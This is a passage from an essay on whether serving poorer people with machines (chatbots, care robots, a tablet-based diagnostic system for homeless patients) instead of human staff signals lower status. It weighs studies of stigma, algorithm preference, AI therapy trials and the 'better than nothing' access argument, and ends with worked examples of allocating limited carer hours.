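This is a good reply to anyone who treats human contact as valuable in itself, but there is little evidence that older people want robots for intimate care. It comes mainly from one woman and a few carers, and most participants wanted Pepper to fetch things or do the laundry. Holthöwer and van Doorn cite an earlier study in which older people preferred a robot's help with housework and medication reminders but a person's help with shaving and getting dressed. The woman in Switzerland also objected to the number of caregivers who saw her, so a single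 regular carer might have satisfied her too.

If an older person wants a robot for washing, the bathroom is a good place for it. Visitors won't see it there, so it is less likely than a robot on the kitchen table to signal to the neighbours that the person needs help or that a machine has replaced human care.

### Choosing a machine because officials may be biased

Some people fear unfair decisions more than embarrassment. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested this with a fictional news story about a local government choosing between police officers and a red-light camera for a troublesome junction. Its photograph showed either two white or two Black officers. According to Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, 116 Black and 278 white people took part.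 Among Black participants, 59 percent preferred the camera when the officers were white, compared with 43 percent when they were Black. The officers' race made no significant difference to white participants.

A camera does not provide care, and part of its appeal was probably that it cannot search a car. Black participants who saw the white officers worried more about searches. Still, the study shows that people's view of a machine can depend on which humans it would replace.

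Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) studied the question in a hospital setting in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*. In four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore, participants imagined having Covid-19 symptoms and choosing between two hospitals, one where a doctor decided which patients got priority and one where an algorithm did. Some participants first read about unequal rates of death or infection. The table shows how many of the 860 people in the last study chose the algorithm.

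| Participants | Read nothing about inequality | Read about unequal death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino and Indigenous | 21% | 33% |
| White | 17% | 20% |

Only the rise in the first row is statistically significant, although the two rises do not differ significantly from each other. The overall effect fell just short of significance when the researchers included people who had failed attention checks. An earlier study in the series found a larger shift among Black participants, but the researchers had told them that white doctors tend to under-diagnose Black patients. In the last study, two-thirds of the Black, Latino and Indigenous participants chose the doctor even after reading about unequal death rates, so a hospital that cited this research to send all such patients to an algorithm would go against the choice most of them made.

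Later studies give mixed support. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments with 961 people, who preferred algorithms more when they attributed inequality to external causes. But *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) found that although American parents overall rated algorithms that allocate help in schools as fairer than traditional methods, their judgments showed no consistent pattern by race or ethnicity.

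In the most relevant follow-up, *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gaozhao and Wright asked 970 American adults to choose who should review their applications for welfare benefits. Participants saw pairs of reviewers whose features varied at random, including whether the reviewer was an official or an algorithm. Being human raised a reviewer's chance of selection by about 10 percentage points overall and by about 17 points among Black participants. When the official was not Black, Black participants had no clear preference between the official and the algorithm, although the researchers had predicted that they would prefer the algorithm.

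So distrust of officials can remove people's preference for humans, but in this study it did not make them prefer machines. Participants also thought human reviewers were more likely than AI to apply equity. The police may be a special case, because an encounter with an officer can be dangerous as well as humiliating, or a routine check of a welfare form may not have seemed important enough to worry about.

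People who hope a machine will be impartial may also be mistaken. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave nine AI programs 1,000 emergency-room cases and changed details such as the patient's race, income or housing while keeping the symptoms the same. The recommendations often changed. A patient might feel no contempt from such a system and still get different treatment because she is poor, which would be harder for her to notice than a receptionist's sneer.

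### Preferences formed under bad alternatives

Even a clear preference for a machine may depend more on the alternatives than on the machine. Suppose Owen has an embarrassing rash and would dread showing it to any doctor, however kind. Grace has nothing embarrassing to discuss, but the receptionist at her clinic sneers at people on public insurance. Both would choose a machine over the sneering receptionist. If the clinic hired a kind receptionist, Grace would go back to the desk, but Owen would still use the machine.

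Figures on how many patients use the machine don't show how many see it as a good service, as Owen does, and how many use it to avoid bad service from people, as Grace does. The experiments offer some clues. Jin and colleagues' participants had no reason to expect rudeness, but they still wanted a chatbot for the diarrhoea medicine, as Owen would. The low-income shoppers behaved more like Grace, because their preference for a machine weakened in a shop where they felt less out of place. So did Black participants in Miller and Keiser's study, who liked the camera less when the officers were Black.

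Some people turn to machines because they have no person to turn to. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health, and gender and sexual health. Some feared that people would judge or mock them. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area said she would feel much more comfortable asking a chatbot than a person who might be biased. Others said they had nobody else to ask or could not pay for professional help. One said that AI was free but added, "I'd rather an actual therapist in all cases."

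This last person does not like the chatbot better and knows what they would choose if they had the money, so researchers can find that out with a survey. It is harder to detect what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form by getting used to poor options, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Someone whom doctors have dismissed for years may sincerely say that she prefers a machine. Asking her what she would choose in a better world may not help, because she has stopped imagining one. A better test would be to give her a respectful doctor for several months and then let her choose again.

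For now, we should not dismiss her preference for the machine. She knows how the clinic has treated her, and taking the machine away would only send her back to the same doctors. Her preference is a good reason to let her use it, but the clinic should keep trying to improve.

The survey also suggests that people who face more stigma don't necessarily like machines more. LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, though this estimate is uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people. Only a third of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots in general, compared with nearly three-quarters of the other LGBTQ+ participants. One man would not discuss his gender with a chatbot because he feared that the government might use it to track transgender people. Like those who chose a chatbot over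 a friend, he wanted to avoid exposure, but he worried more about a record of what he said than about the conversation itself.

### Leaving the contempt in place

Using the machine spares Grace the receptionist's contempt for people on public insurance, but other patients on public insurance who have to go to the desk still face it. The clinic may also get fewer complaints, because the patients with the most reason to complain no longer deal with the receptionist.

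Privacy can also preserve shame by hiding how common claiming is. The food-stamp study suggested that people are less ashamed of claiming where their neighbours do it too. If everyone claims alone on a phone, each person avoids an awkward moment but may go on thinking that they are unusual.

Automation can also remove an encounter without removing the burden behind it. A driver may be glad that no officer stopped her but still be unable to pay the fine. Many Americans welcome traffic cameras as a way to limit contact with the police. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool* describes a survey of 1,468 adults, some of whom read that a camera programme was meant to reduce racial bias and minimise such contact. Reading this raised the odds of support by 88 percent, according to *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition*, though the plausible range was wide.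 Yet Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers (2024), in *Automated Stategraft*, argue that automated fines increasingly burden Black communities.

Grace still has no duty to put up with insults so that the clinic will reform, just as a closeted teenager who asks a chatbot about his sexuality doesn't owe his neighbours a chance to become more tolerant. The responsibility lies with the institution. If a clinic learns that its staff insult patients on public insurance and responds by sending those patients to a machine, it protects them by moving them away from the desk, while the staff who insulted them keep serving everyone else. Grace could reasonably take this as a further sign of her rank, since the clinic probably wouldn't have asked Anne to move.

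### When relief outweighs the signal

A machine helps most when the task is sensitive or the staff are hostile. Even well-treated patients have reason to want a machine for a sensitive task, so offering one implies little about any particular patient. Patients who face hostile staff have a more urgent reason to want one, but the benefit lasts only as long as the hostility, which the clinic should be trying to end.

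Using a machine lowers people's status less when they choose it freely and use it privately. If Grace could see a person just as soon but picks the machine, she is using it because she prefers it, and the clinic has not treated her as lower in status by providing it. Using it at home would hide this from onlookers, but her data must also be private, or she may avoid a receptionist's judgment but leave a record that many more people can read.

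Beth's booth falls short on all these points. A cough is not embarrassing, she has no particular reason to fear the doctor, her plan gave her no choice, and other patients can see the booth. If she had come about a sexually transmitted infection, and the clinic had let both her and Anne choose between seeing a doctor and consulting the same system privately by phone, she might well have preferred the machine and thought no less of herself for using it.

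## Whether a machine is better than no help at all

Beth minds that her clinic gave a doctor to Anne and not to her. Some places have no doctor for anyone. NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026) reports that more than 190 rural American hospitals closed between 2005 and early 2024. Mehmet Oz, who leads the federal agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, said at a mental health event that the best way to help some of these communities would be "AI-based avatars". Many people online mocked him, though one wrote that the idea was not ideal but "better than nothing."

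### The access argument

Put more fully, the reply runs as follows.

1. Some people have no doctor, therapist or tutor and will not get one soon.
2. A machine would do these people more good than harm.
3. Refusing them the machine because richer people get a human would leave them worse off, and would not give them a human either.
4. It is wrong to make people worse off for the sake of equal treatment when nobody gains.

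Therefore institutions should offer them the machine.

Someone can accept all of this and still believe that the machine signals lower status. The fourth premise of the case against machine service allows for a "strong reason", and this argument supplies one.

In mental health, the alternative to a machine is often no help at all. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waits average more than three months.

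Some people who work with poor patients fear that AI will reach those patients too late. Amirfar (2025), who raises this concern in *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap*, is an administrator at a Brooklyn hospital for underserved patients, where electronic records and telemedicine also arrived late. If he is right, campaigners who try to protect the poor by keeping AI away from them could exclude them from new technology again.

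The second step needs evidence, because bad advice can be worse than none. Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a feature of OpenAI's chatbot that draws on users' medical records. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of true emergencies, and advised people with conditions such as impending respiratory failure to seek care within a day or two. Without the chatbot, some of them might have gone straight to hospital. Later versions may do better, but people without a doctor have nobody to catch the remaining mistakes.

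### Levelling down

The fourth step comes from a well-known objection to egalitarianism. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it would not help any blind person. Most people find this absurd. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, find a similar problem in software. Engineers can make a cancer-screening system equally accurate for two groups by making it less accurate for the group it used to serve better, and the system would then score as fairer on the usual measures.

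Refusing a machine to the poor differs from these cases because it takes nothing from the rich. Suppose Anne's care is worth 10 points, a machine's care 6 and no care 0. Giving the machine to someone with no doctor narrows the gap between that person and Anne from 10 points to 4. So anyone who wants people's health to be more equal should want the poor to have the machine, and an egalitarian who opposes it must be concerned about something else, such as social standing.

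Larry Temkin, who defends equality as one value among several, accepts that blinding the sighted would improve equality but condemns it because it would be terrible in other ways. He also questions the assumption that something can be bad in some respect only if it is bad for somebody. A world where cruel people flourish and saints suffer seems unjust even if no other arrangement would have been better for any of them. This is a good defence of equality as a value, but it gives no reason to leave a sick person untreated.

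Relational egalitarians reply more usefully that losing status is one way of being worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues count stigma and unequal concern as real harms. If using the machine carries a stigma, then refusing it spares patients that harm, a benefit the third step of the access argument overlooks. But the harm would have to be very large to outweigh an untreated infection, and patients who feel it that strongly can turn the machine down themselves.

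Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer "levelling up", in which designers set a minimum standard that a system must meet for every group. A health service could likewise decide how often a serious illness may go undetected, whether a machine or a doctor sees the patient. If the machine could not meet that standard in an encampment, the service would have to improve the machine or send a doctor. Requiring only that the machine be "better than nothing" sets no such minimum, since even a very poor service can pass that test.

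### A tablet in the encampment

Akido, a Los Angeles company that runs clinics and street medicine teams, uses an AI system called ScopeAI to treat homeless people. CalMatters' *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?* describes how a visit works. An outreach worker without medical training meets the patient with a tablet or laptop. ScopeAI listens and suggests questions, adapting them to the answers, then proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. A doctor elsewhere reviews these, usually on the same day, and can approve them, change them or arrange to see the patient. In a demonstration with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing, the system suggested a diagnosis of chronic bronchitis or a related lung disease, and proposed a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler.

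Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, pays for the care. Akido began using the system in Los Angeles encampments in 2023, has since expanded to Kern County, and plans to use it in Bay Area shelters. In one survey, nearly a quarter of homeless Californians said they had gone without needed medical care in the previous six months, and only 39 percent had a primary care provider.

Akido Labs reports impressive results. CalMatters has relayed them, as have *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* (Fierce Healthcare), *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) and *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026).

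| Measure | Akido's figure |
|---|---|
| Homeless patients per doctor | About 200 before ScopeAI, nearly 350 with it |
| Patients who see a provider on the day they enrol | 65% |
| Patients still in care after six months | 70% |
| Emergency department visits | Down 40% "in some areas", and later down 55% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three suggestions | 99% |

None of these reports describes a comparison group. People often enrol when they are ill, so their emergency visits might have fallen anyway. A street team can also prevent such visits without AI. In *Impact of Street Medicine on Emergency Department Use*, homeless patients said in 63 percent of encounters that they would have gone to an emergency department without the team. The reports' figures may show that sending somebody to an encampment helps, whether or not that person has a tablet.

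Akido's 99 percent accuracy figure also needs an independent check. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google tested its own diagnostic AI on patients at a primary care clinic, and the AI's top three suggestions included the final diagnosis 75 percent of the time. The patients and methods were different, so this doesn't show that Akido's figure is wrong, but 99 percent would be remarkable among people who often have no medical records.

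The doctor's review is the main safeguard, but it may be hurried, judging by the company's own numbers. Akido told Healthcare Innovation that patients average 2.2 visits a month. A doctor responsible for 350 patients would have 770 visits to review each month, or about 37 every working day. With 200 patients, it would be about 21 a day. A doctor checking 37 cases a day has little time for each, though other clinicians may share the work and most visits may be simple.

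Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, argued in the *Guardian* that companies should not experiment on homeless and low-income patients to introduce AI. Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, told CalMatters that the approach would not generally work for homeless people. He had recently treated a man with scabies. The usual treatment is a body wash, but the man had no shower, so Feldman gave him pills. The man needed a second dose a week later, and Feldman had to decide whether to give it to him right away and risk it being stolen, send him to a pharmacy, or try to find him again. He thinks neither AI nor a doctor who had never met the man could have made that decision.

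This objection is about the quality of the service. It is partly answered by having an outreach worker beside the tent, who can see that there is no shower. Feldman's point applies more strongly to the remote doctor, who has to rely on what the worker and the software pass on.

Supporters say the outreach worker is an advantage. Steve Good runs Five Keys, which is bringing ScopeAI into its San Francisco shelters. He expects a worker with the software to have more time to get to know a patient than a doctor rushing to the next visit. The software takes over part of the doctor's job, but a worker brings it to the patient. A man in a tent may therefore get more human attention than before, even if less of it comes from a doctor, and could reasonably take that as a sign that somebody thinks he matters.

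The complaint about experimenting bears more directly on rank, because it implies that companies try things on the poor that they would not try on the rich. Akido can now answer that it uses ScopeAI everywhere. It announced in July 2026 that it was expanding the system across its 100 clinics, and it also accepts commercial insurance. But Pennic describes software that gives physicians a head start during the visit, whereas in the encampments the physician is usually somewhere else. If privately insured patients have a doctor in the room and homeless patients reach one through a tablet, homeless patients don't get the same attention from a doctor, even though the software is the same.

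### Therapy without a therapist

AI therapy can reach people with no human involved, and researchers have tested it more carefully. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds that the chatbots reduced depression modestly (d = 0.40). In eight studies of anxiety, they made almost no difference (d = 0.03).

Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Both chatbots lowered depression scores by similar amounts on one of two questionnaires (d = 0.47 and 0.44), and neither had a clear effect on anxiety or well-being. Only 39 percent of the therapy-chatbot group completed all nine sessions.

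Results look better when there is no control group. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 Americans who used a system made by Slingshot AI, where some of the researchers work. Average depression scores fell sharply over ten weeks (d = 0.93). But some people recover without treatment, and the researchers classed 57 percent of users as not responding.

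A Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), tested a nine-week online course for people with social anxiety. One group got weekly written feedback from a human therapist. Another got feedback that a language model drafted and a psychologist checked but never changed. A third took the course without feedback, and a fourth was on a waiting list.

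Those who took the course improved much more than those who waited (d = 1.23). There was no significant difference between human and AI feedback, and being told that the feedback came from AI made no detectable difference to symptoms. This is encouraging, since people had expected less of AI beforehand. But the trial stopped early, with 263 of the planned 480 participants, and the researchers could not rule out that AI was worse by more than the margin they had set. The large benefit also includes people who took the course without any feedback, so it cannot all be attributed to the AI.

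This evidence makes the second step of the access argument plausible for people with mild or moderate depression, but it is less informative about those in the greatest need. The Swedish researchers excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone already in psychiatric treatment. A county therefore could not rely on either trial to justify sending its most troubled patients to a chatbot.

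Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher at the University of Minnesota, told NPR that Oz's proposal felt like "a two-tiered system" and wondered whether he would want an avatar to treat his own family. Public payment could create such a system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a new federal programme lets Medicaid pay for AI-powered wellness apps for the first time. If Medicaid covered an app but paid therapists too little for most to accept its patients, those patients would get the app while privately insured people chose between an app and a therapist.

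Bertina and Shakeri (2026) note in *Irresponsible Counselors* that several US states restrict or prohibit therapy by AI without professional oversight. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may still use them for administrative work. Nevada passed restrictions the same year. Utah's lighter rule requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human.

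A ban applies to everyone, but people who can pay for a therapist lose little. If the banned chatbots help and no therapists replace them, the access argument counts against the law. Legislators can answer that a chatbot sold as a therapist might fail a suicidal patient, which is a good reason for a ban if the risk is high enough. They can also object that the label "AI therapist" misleads people, but a state can ban the label without banning the chatbot. People without a therapist may still turn to ChatGPT, which performed about as well as the specialised chatbot in the trial by Kuta and colleagues.

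### Better than what?

Ray lives in a tent in Los Angeles and has an infected foot. An outreach worker with a tablet visits him, and a doctor he never meets approves an antibiotic. Whether this is good enough depends on what we compare it with.

| Compared with | What we need to know | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No service | Whether the visit does more good than harm | Probably better, if the doctor catches serious mistakes |
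| The service others get | Whether Anne's doctor would treat the foot better, and whether Ray is treated as her equal | Quality unproven, and Ray gets less of a doctor's time |
| Staff for the same money | Whether a team without the software would do more good | Depends on what each team costs |

People who make the access argument use the first comparison, and people who complain of two tiers use the second. Both groups can be right about Ray, because he is better off than he was but still has less than Anne.

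The third comparison gets less attention, but health departments need it most. If a doctor can care for 350 patients with ScopeAI and 200 without it, a team that uses it reaches more people for the same money as long as it costs less than 1.75 times as much (350 ÷ 200). If a team without ScopeAI costs $500,000, a team with it could cost up to $875,000 before the advantage disappeared. Akido also told Healthcare Innovation that its providers were seeing 2.5 to 3 times as many patients as before, which would allow a much higher cost. Neither figure shows whether each patient gets equally good care.

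Staff can achieve a good deal without AI. The American Hospital Association's *UChicago Medicine Reduces Non-urgent ED Visits by 45% with Patient Advocates* describes workers who help people in a Chicago emergency department find a regular clinic. Those patients are not comparable with people in encampments, but such workers are another option a health department could fund besides software or doctors.

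The first comparison also depends on California's spending, which is part of the reason Ray has no doctor. According to The Columbian, the number of street medicine teams in the state had doubled in two years to at least 50 by 2023, with 20 more planned. If the state had paid for twice as many, Ray might have had a doctor, and nobody could then have defended the tablet on the grounds that the alternative was nothing.

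It matters who argues that a machine is better than no help. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A friend could decently give the parents this advice, but the kidnapper cannot, because he is the reason the child won't be returned without payment.

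A government can help cause the lack of care that it then uses to justify offering a machine. In 2025 Congress passed a law expected to reduce Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over a decade. The same law created a five-year, $50 billion fund for rural health, and many states plan to spend some of their share on AI, according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*. Steve Good does not set Medicaid's budget and can honestly say that his shelter's residents would otherwise see nobody. A politician who voted for the cuts would have to defend them before making the same argument.

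Some shortages, however, come from a lack of workers rather than money. Training a doctor takes many years, and Akido's Matt Siegler says that few people are committed enough to practise medicine in the street. Where a county has the money but cannot find anyone to hire, the alternative to a machine really is no service for now.

### When a stopgap becomes permanent

Barnhart argues that chatbots could make politicians complacent and delay investment in clinics and staff, which would help prolong the shortage. Barnhart presents this as a plausible risk that research has not fully established. It would happen only if chatbots reduced the pressure to hire staff and the government then hired fewer people than it otherwise would have.

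KFF Health News found that many states' plans for the rural fund mention tracking only how widely providers adopt AI. Vermont will ask organisations how many clinicians and patients its AI note-takers serve, but not how much time they save. A state that counts only users could report that it had solved a shortage while patients were still waiting for a doctor.

Payment rates could also make the change hard to reverse. Empirical Health, which sells health tests, says that a new Medicare programme pays so little, $200 to $400, that providers have to use AI. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a clinic could not later afford to replace the software with nurses.

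It is much harder to establish whether governments would otherwise have hired people. England stopped subsidising human tutors before ministers announced their AI tools, so the tools did not cause the cut, though they may make it easier to leave in place. We also can't tell from the size of Utah's online preschool programme whether the state would otherwise have paid for classrooms.

PHTI's *Virtual OUD Solutions Assessment Report* (2025) found that telehealth treatment for opioid addiction worked as well as treatment in person, but that most of the services had not measurably increased the number of previously untreated people who got medication-based care. A service can therefore attract funding as a way to reach people with no care and mostly serve people who could have got it elsewhere. This weakens the claim that users would otherwise have had no care, though it doesn't show that clinics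 closed.

Machines could also increase the demand for staff. If ScopeAI finds heart disease in people who have not seen a doctor for years, clinicians will have to treat it. Akido says its sickest patients have four or five visits a month. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital in rural Nebraska, told KFF Health News that AI probably could not save enough money to keep a failing rural hospital open.

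A machine that helps everyone who uses it can still leave a town worse off if accepting it prevents the town from getting better help. Suppose a machine gives a town 3 points of benefit a year and a staffed clinic would give it 8. If the town accepts the machine and therefore never opens the clinic, it gets 30 points over ten years. If it refuses the machine and opens the clinic after *n* years, it gets 8 × (10 − *n*) points, which equals 30 when *n* is 6.25. So the town does better to refuse the machine only if the clinic would then open in less than 6.25 years.

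Towns rarely know *n*. The people who go without care while they wait are not always the ones who benefit later, and some may die first. It is hard to justify withholding treatment from Ray so that his suffering will put pressure on the state. Campaigners can demand more doctors while letting him have the tablet.

### Offering a machine and removing a person

The access argument gives institutions a good reason to offer a machine to people who have nobody, provided the machine does more good than harm. It doesn't justify taking human help away from people who already have it. About two in five homeless Californians in the survey had a primary care provider. If a county ended their appointments and sent a tablet instead, it couldn't claim that they would otherwise have no care, because they already had a doctor. The county might still argue that the doctor's time would do more good elsewhere,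 but then it would be asking these patients to give up their doctor for the benefit of others, and would have to explain why it asked them and not Anne.

An institution also cannot use this argument to present the machine as equal to a person. Evidence that a chatbot works better than a waiting list does not show that it works as well as a therapist. The Swedish trial made that second comparison, but its results were inconclusive. If a better trial showed that the chatbot worked as well, the institution could defend it on its merits without mentioning the shortage.

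Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has told senators that AI nurses can give rural patients "concierge care". The phrase usually means a service in which wealthy patients pay extra for easy access to their own doctor. A patient who believed him might see less reason to drive an hour to a hospital if an AI nurse told her that her chest pain could wait.

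## Deciding who gets a machine and who gets a person

A clinic that cannot afford more doctors can still change what its patients infer from the booth. According to the second premise, people see a ranking in who gets a person and who gets a machine, and managers largely decide who gets which. They also decide whether staff stay, how patients can reach them and how to explain the arrangement. Researchers have rarely tested these decisions directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of welfare, care robots and customer service, and some of it may not apply to a clinic.

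### Who uses the machine

Sorting by income is the most likely to signal lower status, because anyone who knows the rule knows that people with less money get the machine. The American experiment with invented benefit programmes supports this, though the effect was small and the experiment did not involve machines. A clinic that sorts by insurance plan is largely sorting by income, even if its managers don't think of it that way.

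If the clinic sorts by need instead and assigns its doctors to the sickest patients, Beth can take being sent to the booth as a sign that she is not very ill. But need is harder to observe than income, so staff have to ask about it, and patients may have to prove that they cannot cope before they can see a person.

If people choose the machine when they could just as easily have had a person, nobody has ranked them. A lottery doesn't rank people either, so a family that loses a draw for a carer may be angry, but the result doesn't reflect anyone's judgment of them. A lottery also ignores need, which is a serious drawback of using one to avoid insulting people. This is an argument, not a finding, because the experiments on status did not compare people who chose a machine with people who drew one by lot.

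The clinic could also send everyone to the booth first. Anne and Beth would then have no reason to compare themselves, like pupils in a school where every lunch is free. This would stop working if Anne and other better-off patients left for a clinic with doctors, because the booth would end up serving people on cheaper plans even though the clinic never sorted anyone.

### Whether the staff stay

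A machine that supplements staff gives people little reason to think that anyone has given up on them. In Seoul, for example, most people who got automated calls also got calls from officials. The evidence that replacing staff sends a worse message comes mostly from what carers and relatives imagined. But if Ruth's robot arrives in the week her care worker's visits end, she will probably connect the two. A council that promises only to supplement its carers could publish the staff hours each client gets before and after the machines arrive, so that people can check.

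Managers may be most tempted to replace staff where the human service is already poor. Pugh told Eisenberg that scripts and manuals degrade connective labour and lead to its automation, because organisations see relationships going badly and decide they "might as well automate it". If she is right, a machine can look good beside the current staff only because managers have stopped them from doing the job well. An agency whose caseworkers read questions from a form could give those caseworkers time to listen before concluding that a chatbot would do as well.

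### Defaults and opting out

Confident patients are more likely to opt out of the machine, so offering that choice gives them an advantage, even though it sounds respectful. Titmuss described richer patients as having the same advantage in the health service.

Suppose 100 confident patients and 100 less confident ones all start with the machine. If 60 of the confident patients ask for a doctor and only 20 of the others do, 40 confident patients and 80 less confident ones stay with the machine. Two-thirds of its users are now less confident patients, even though everyone had the same right to ask for a doctor. If wealthier patients tend to be more confident, onlookers will see the machine as a service for the poor.

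The clinic can reduce this problem by asking every patient at every booking whether they would rather see a doctor or use the machine. Patients can then choose a doctor without having to know beforehand that the option exists, complain or give a reason. The clinic should also check whether patients on cheaper plans choose the machine more often and, if so, find out why.

### Reaching someone who can act

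When hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125, the company's AI assistant offered to connect her to a person. She accepted, and it repeated the offer. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, reports that this happened four times. Pollick could conclude that PayPal did not care enough to fix its broken route to a person, but to feel ranked below other customers, she would need to know that they had got through.

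A clinic could show patients how long the wait for a doctor is and pass their earlier answers on to the doctor so they don't have to repeat them. It should also say which doctor is responsible for the booth's advice. Patients will probably blame the clinic for mistakes anyway, so it would gain little by blaming the software.

Critics object that a human who only approves a machine's output gives the patient no attention. This could happen with the remote doctor in Los Angeles, who may have 37 cases to check in a day. Laws often require only approval. Elliott describes a Georgia law, due to take effect in 2027, that requires a human to review and approve any refusal of care before an insurer issues it. This may prevent bad refusals, but the reviewer never has to speak to the patient.

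An institution should therefore treat a reviewer's approval as a check on quality, and count it as human care only if the reviewer hears from the patient and has the time and authority to change the result. Five-minute calls to all 37 patients would take the doctor about three hours. If that is too long, the clinic can offer a call to anyone who wants one. But it should not tell patients that a doctor is looking after them when the doctor only glances at a screen.

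### What other people can see and what the clinic tells them

Moving the booth's questions to patients' phones would protect Beth from other people's inferences but not from her own.

The explanation affects both. If the booth lets Beth get an X-ray today instead of next week, the clinic should say so, since speed is one reason customers have preferred a bot. That would also be more honest than calling the booth "premium".

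Some people will not believe any explanation. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026), Doctorow, a writer on technology, gives as a rule with few exceptions: "When a company doesn't care about something, they use AI to do it." He is accusing companies of not caring about a task, and a company can care equally little about all its customers. But if people come to see chatbots mainly as a sign of indifference, even institutions that don't rank the people they serve will have to prove that they care, and a working way to reach a person would be better proof than a slogan.

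### A council with 400 hours

Suppose Ruth's council has 1,000 clients and 400 hours of carers' time a week. Every client has a machine for routine tasks, such as reminders and shopping orders. Four hundred clients have high needs, such as help with washing, and the other 600 have lower needs.

The council scores the weekly benefit a carer adds beyond what the machine already does. A full hour is worth 10 points to someone with high needs and 4 to someone with lower needs. Sharing the 400 hours equally among 1,000 people gives each person 24 minutes, which is worth 5 points to someone with high needs and 3 to someone with lower needs. People with lower needs get most of the benefit from a short chat, but 24 minutes is too short to wash and dress someone with high needs properly.

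In this invented example, only 100 of the 400 clients who can pay have high needs, because richer people tend to be healthier. Of the first 400 to ask for a carer, 200 have high needs.

| Rule | High-need clients who get a carer | Total benefit | What people may infer about those left with only the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour for the 400 who can pay | 100 | 2,200 | The council does not think they are worth a carer's time |
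| An hour for the 400 in greatest need | 400 | 4,000 | They are coping fairly well |
| An hour for the first 400 who ask | 200 | 2,800 | They did not want a carer, or asked too late |
| 24 minutes for everyone | 400 | 3,800 | Nobody is in this position |

Selling the hours does worst on both counts. It leaves 300 people with high needs alone with a machine, and everyone knows they are there because they could not pay. Even drawing 400 names at random would do better. On average, the draw would pick 160 people with high needs and 240 with lower needs, for a total of 2,560 points, and the result would imply nothing about anyone's worth.

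The one serious argument for selling is that the council could spend the money on more carers. If each visit brings in £10 and a carer costs £20 an hour, 400 paying clients would fund 200 extra hours. Giving those hours to people with high needs who cannot pay would raise the total to 4,200 points. But the council could instead assign carers by need and charge only the 100 high-need clients who can afford it. Their fees would fund 50 extra hours, and if these went to people with lower needs, the total would again be 4,200. Everyone with high needs would have a carer, and nobody would have paid to get one ahead of someone else.

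Assigning carers by need also changes what the machine signals. If Ruth has lower needs and her neighbours know the rule, they can take her robot as a sign that she is managing, and a visiting carer as a sign of frailty. If they don't know the rule, they may notice only that carers have stopped visiting her. The council therefore has to publish the rule. It also has to assess people without humiliating them, and reassess them when their health changes.

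Giving the hours to those who ask respects people's wishes only if there are enough hours for everyone who asks. If 600 people ask, the council has created a queue, and 200 of them are turned away because they asked too late. Others with high needs may never ask, out of shame or because nobody told them they could.

The equal rule protects everyone's standing within the council's service, though clients may still compare themselves with people who hire private carers. Critics object that it spends scarce staff time on people who need it less. In this example, the equal rule produces 200 fewer points than assigning by need, because the 600 clients with lower needs get 240 of the 400 hours. If a 24-minute visit were worth more than 5.5 points to someone with high needs, the equal rule would produce the greater total.

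Travel time strengthens the objection. If the carers' 400 hours include ten minutes of travel per visit, a one-hour slot leaves 50 minutes with the client, but a 24-minute slot leaves only 14. A carer with 14 minutes will probably work through a checklist, and a client might well prefer the machine to that.

The council could compromise by giving each of the 600 clients with lower needs a half-hour visit every four weeks. This would take 75 hours a week and leave almost 49 minutes a week, including travel, for each client with high needs. Nobody would have only a machine, and a carer would have a regular chance to notice if someone like Ruth was getting worse.

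### Selling access to a person

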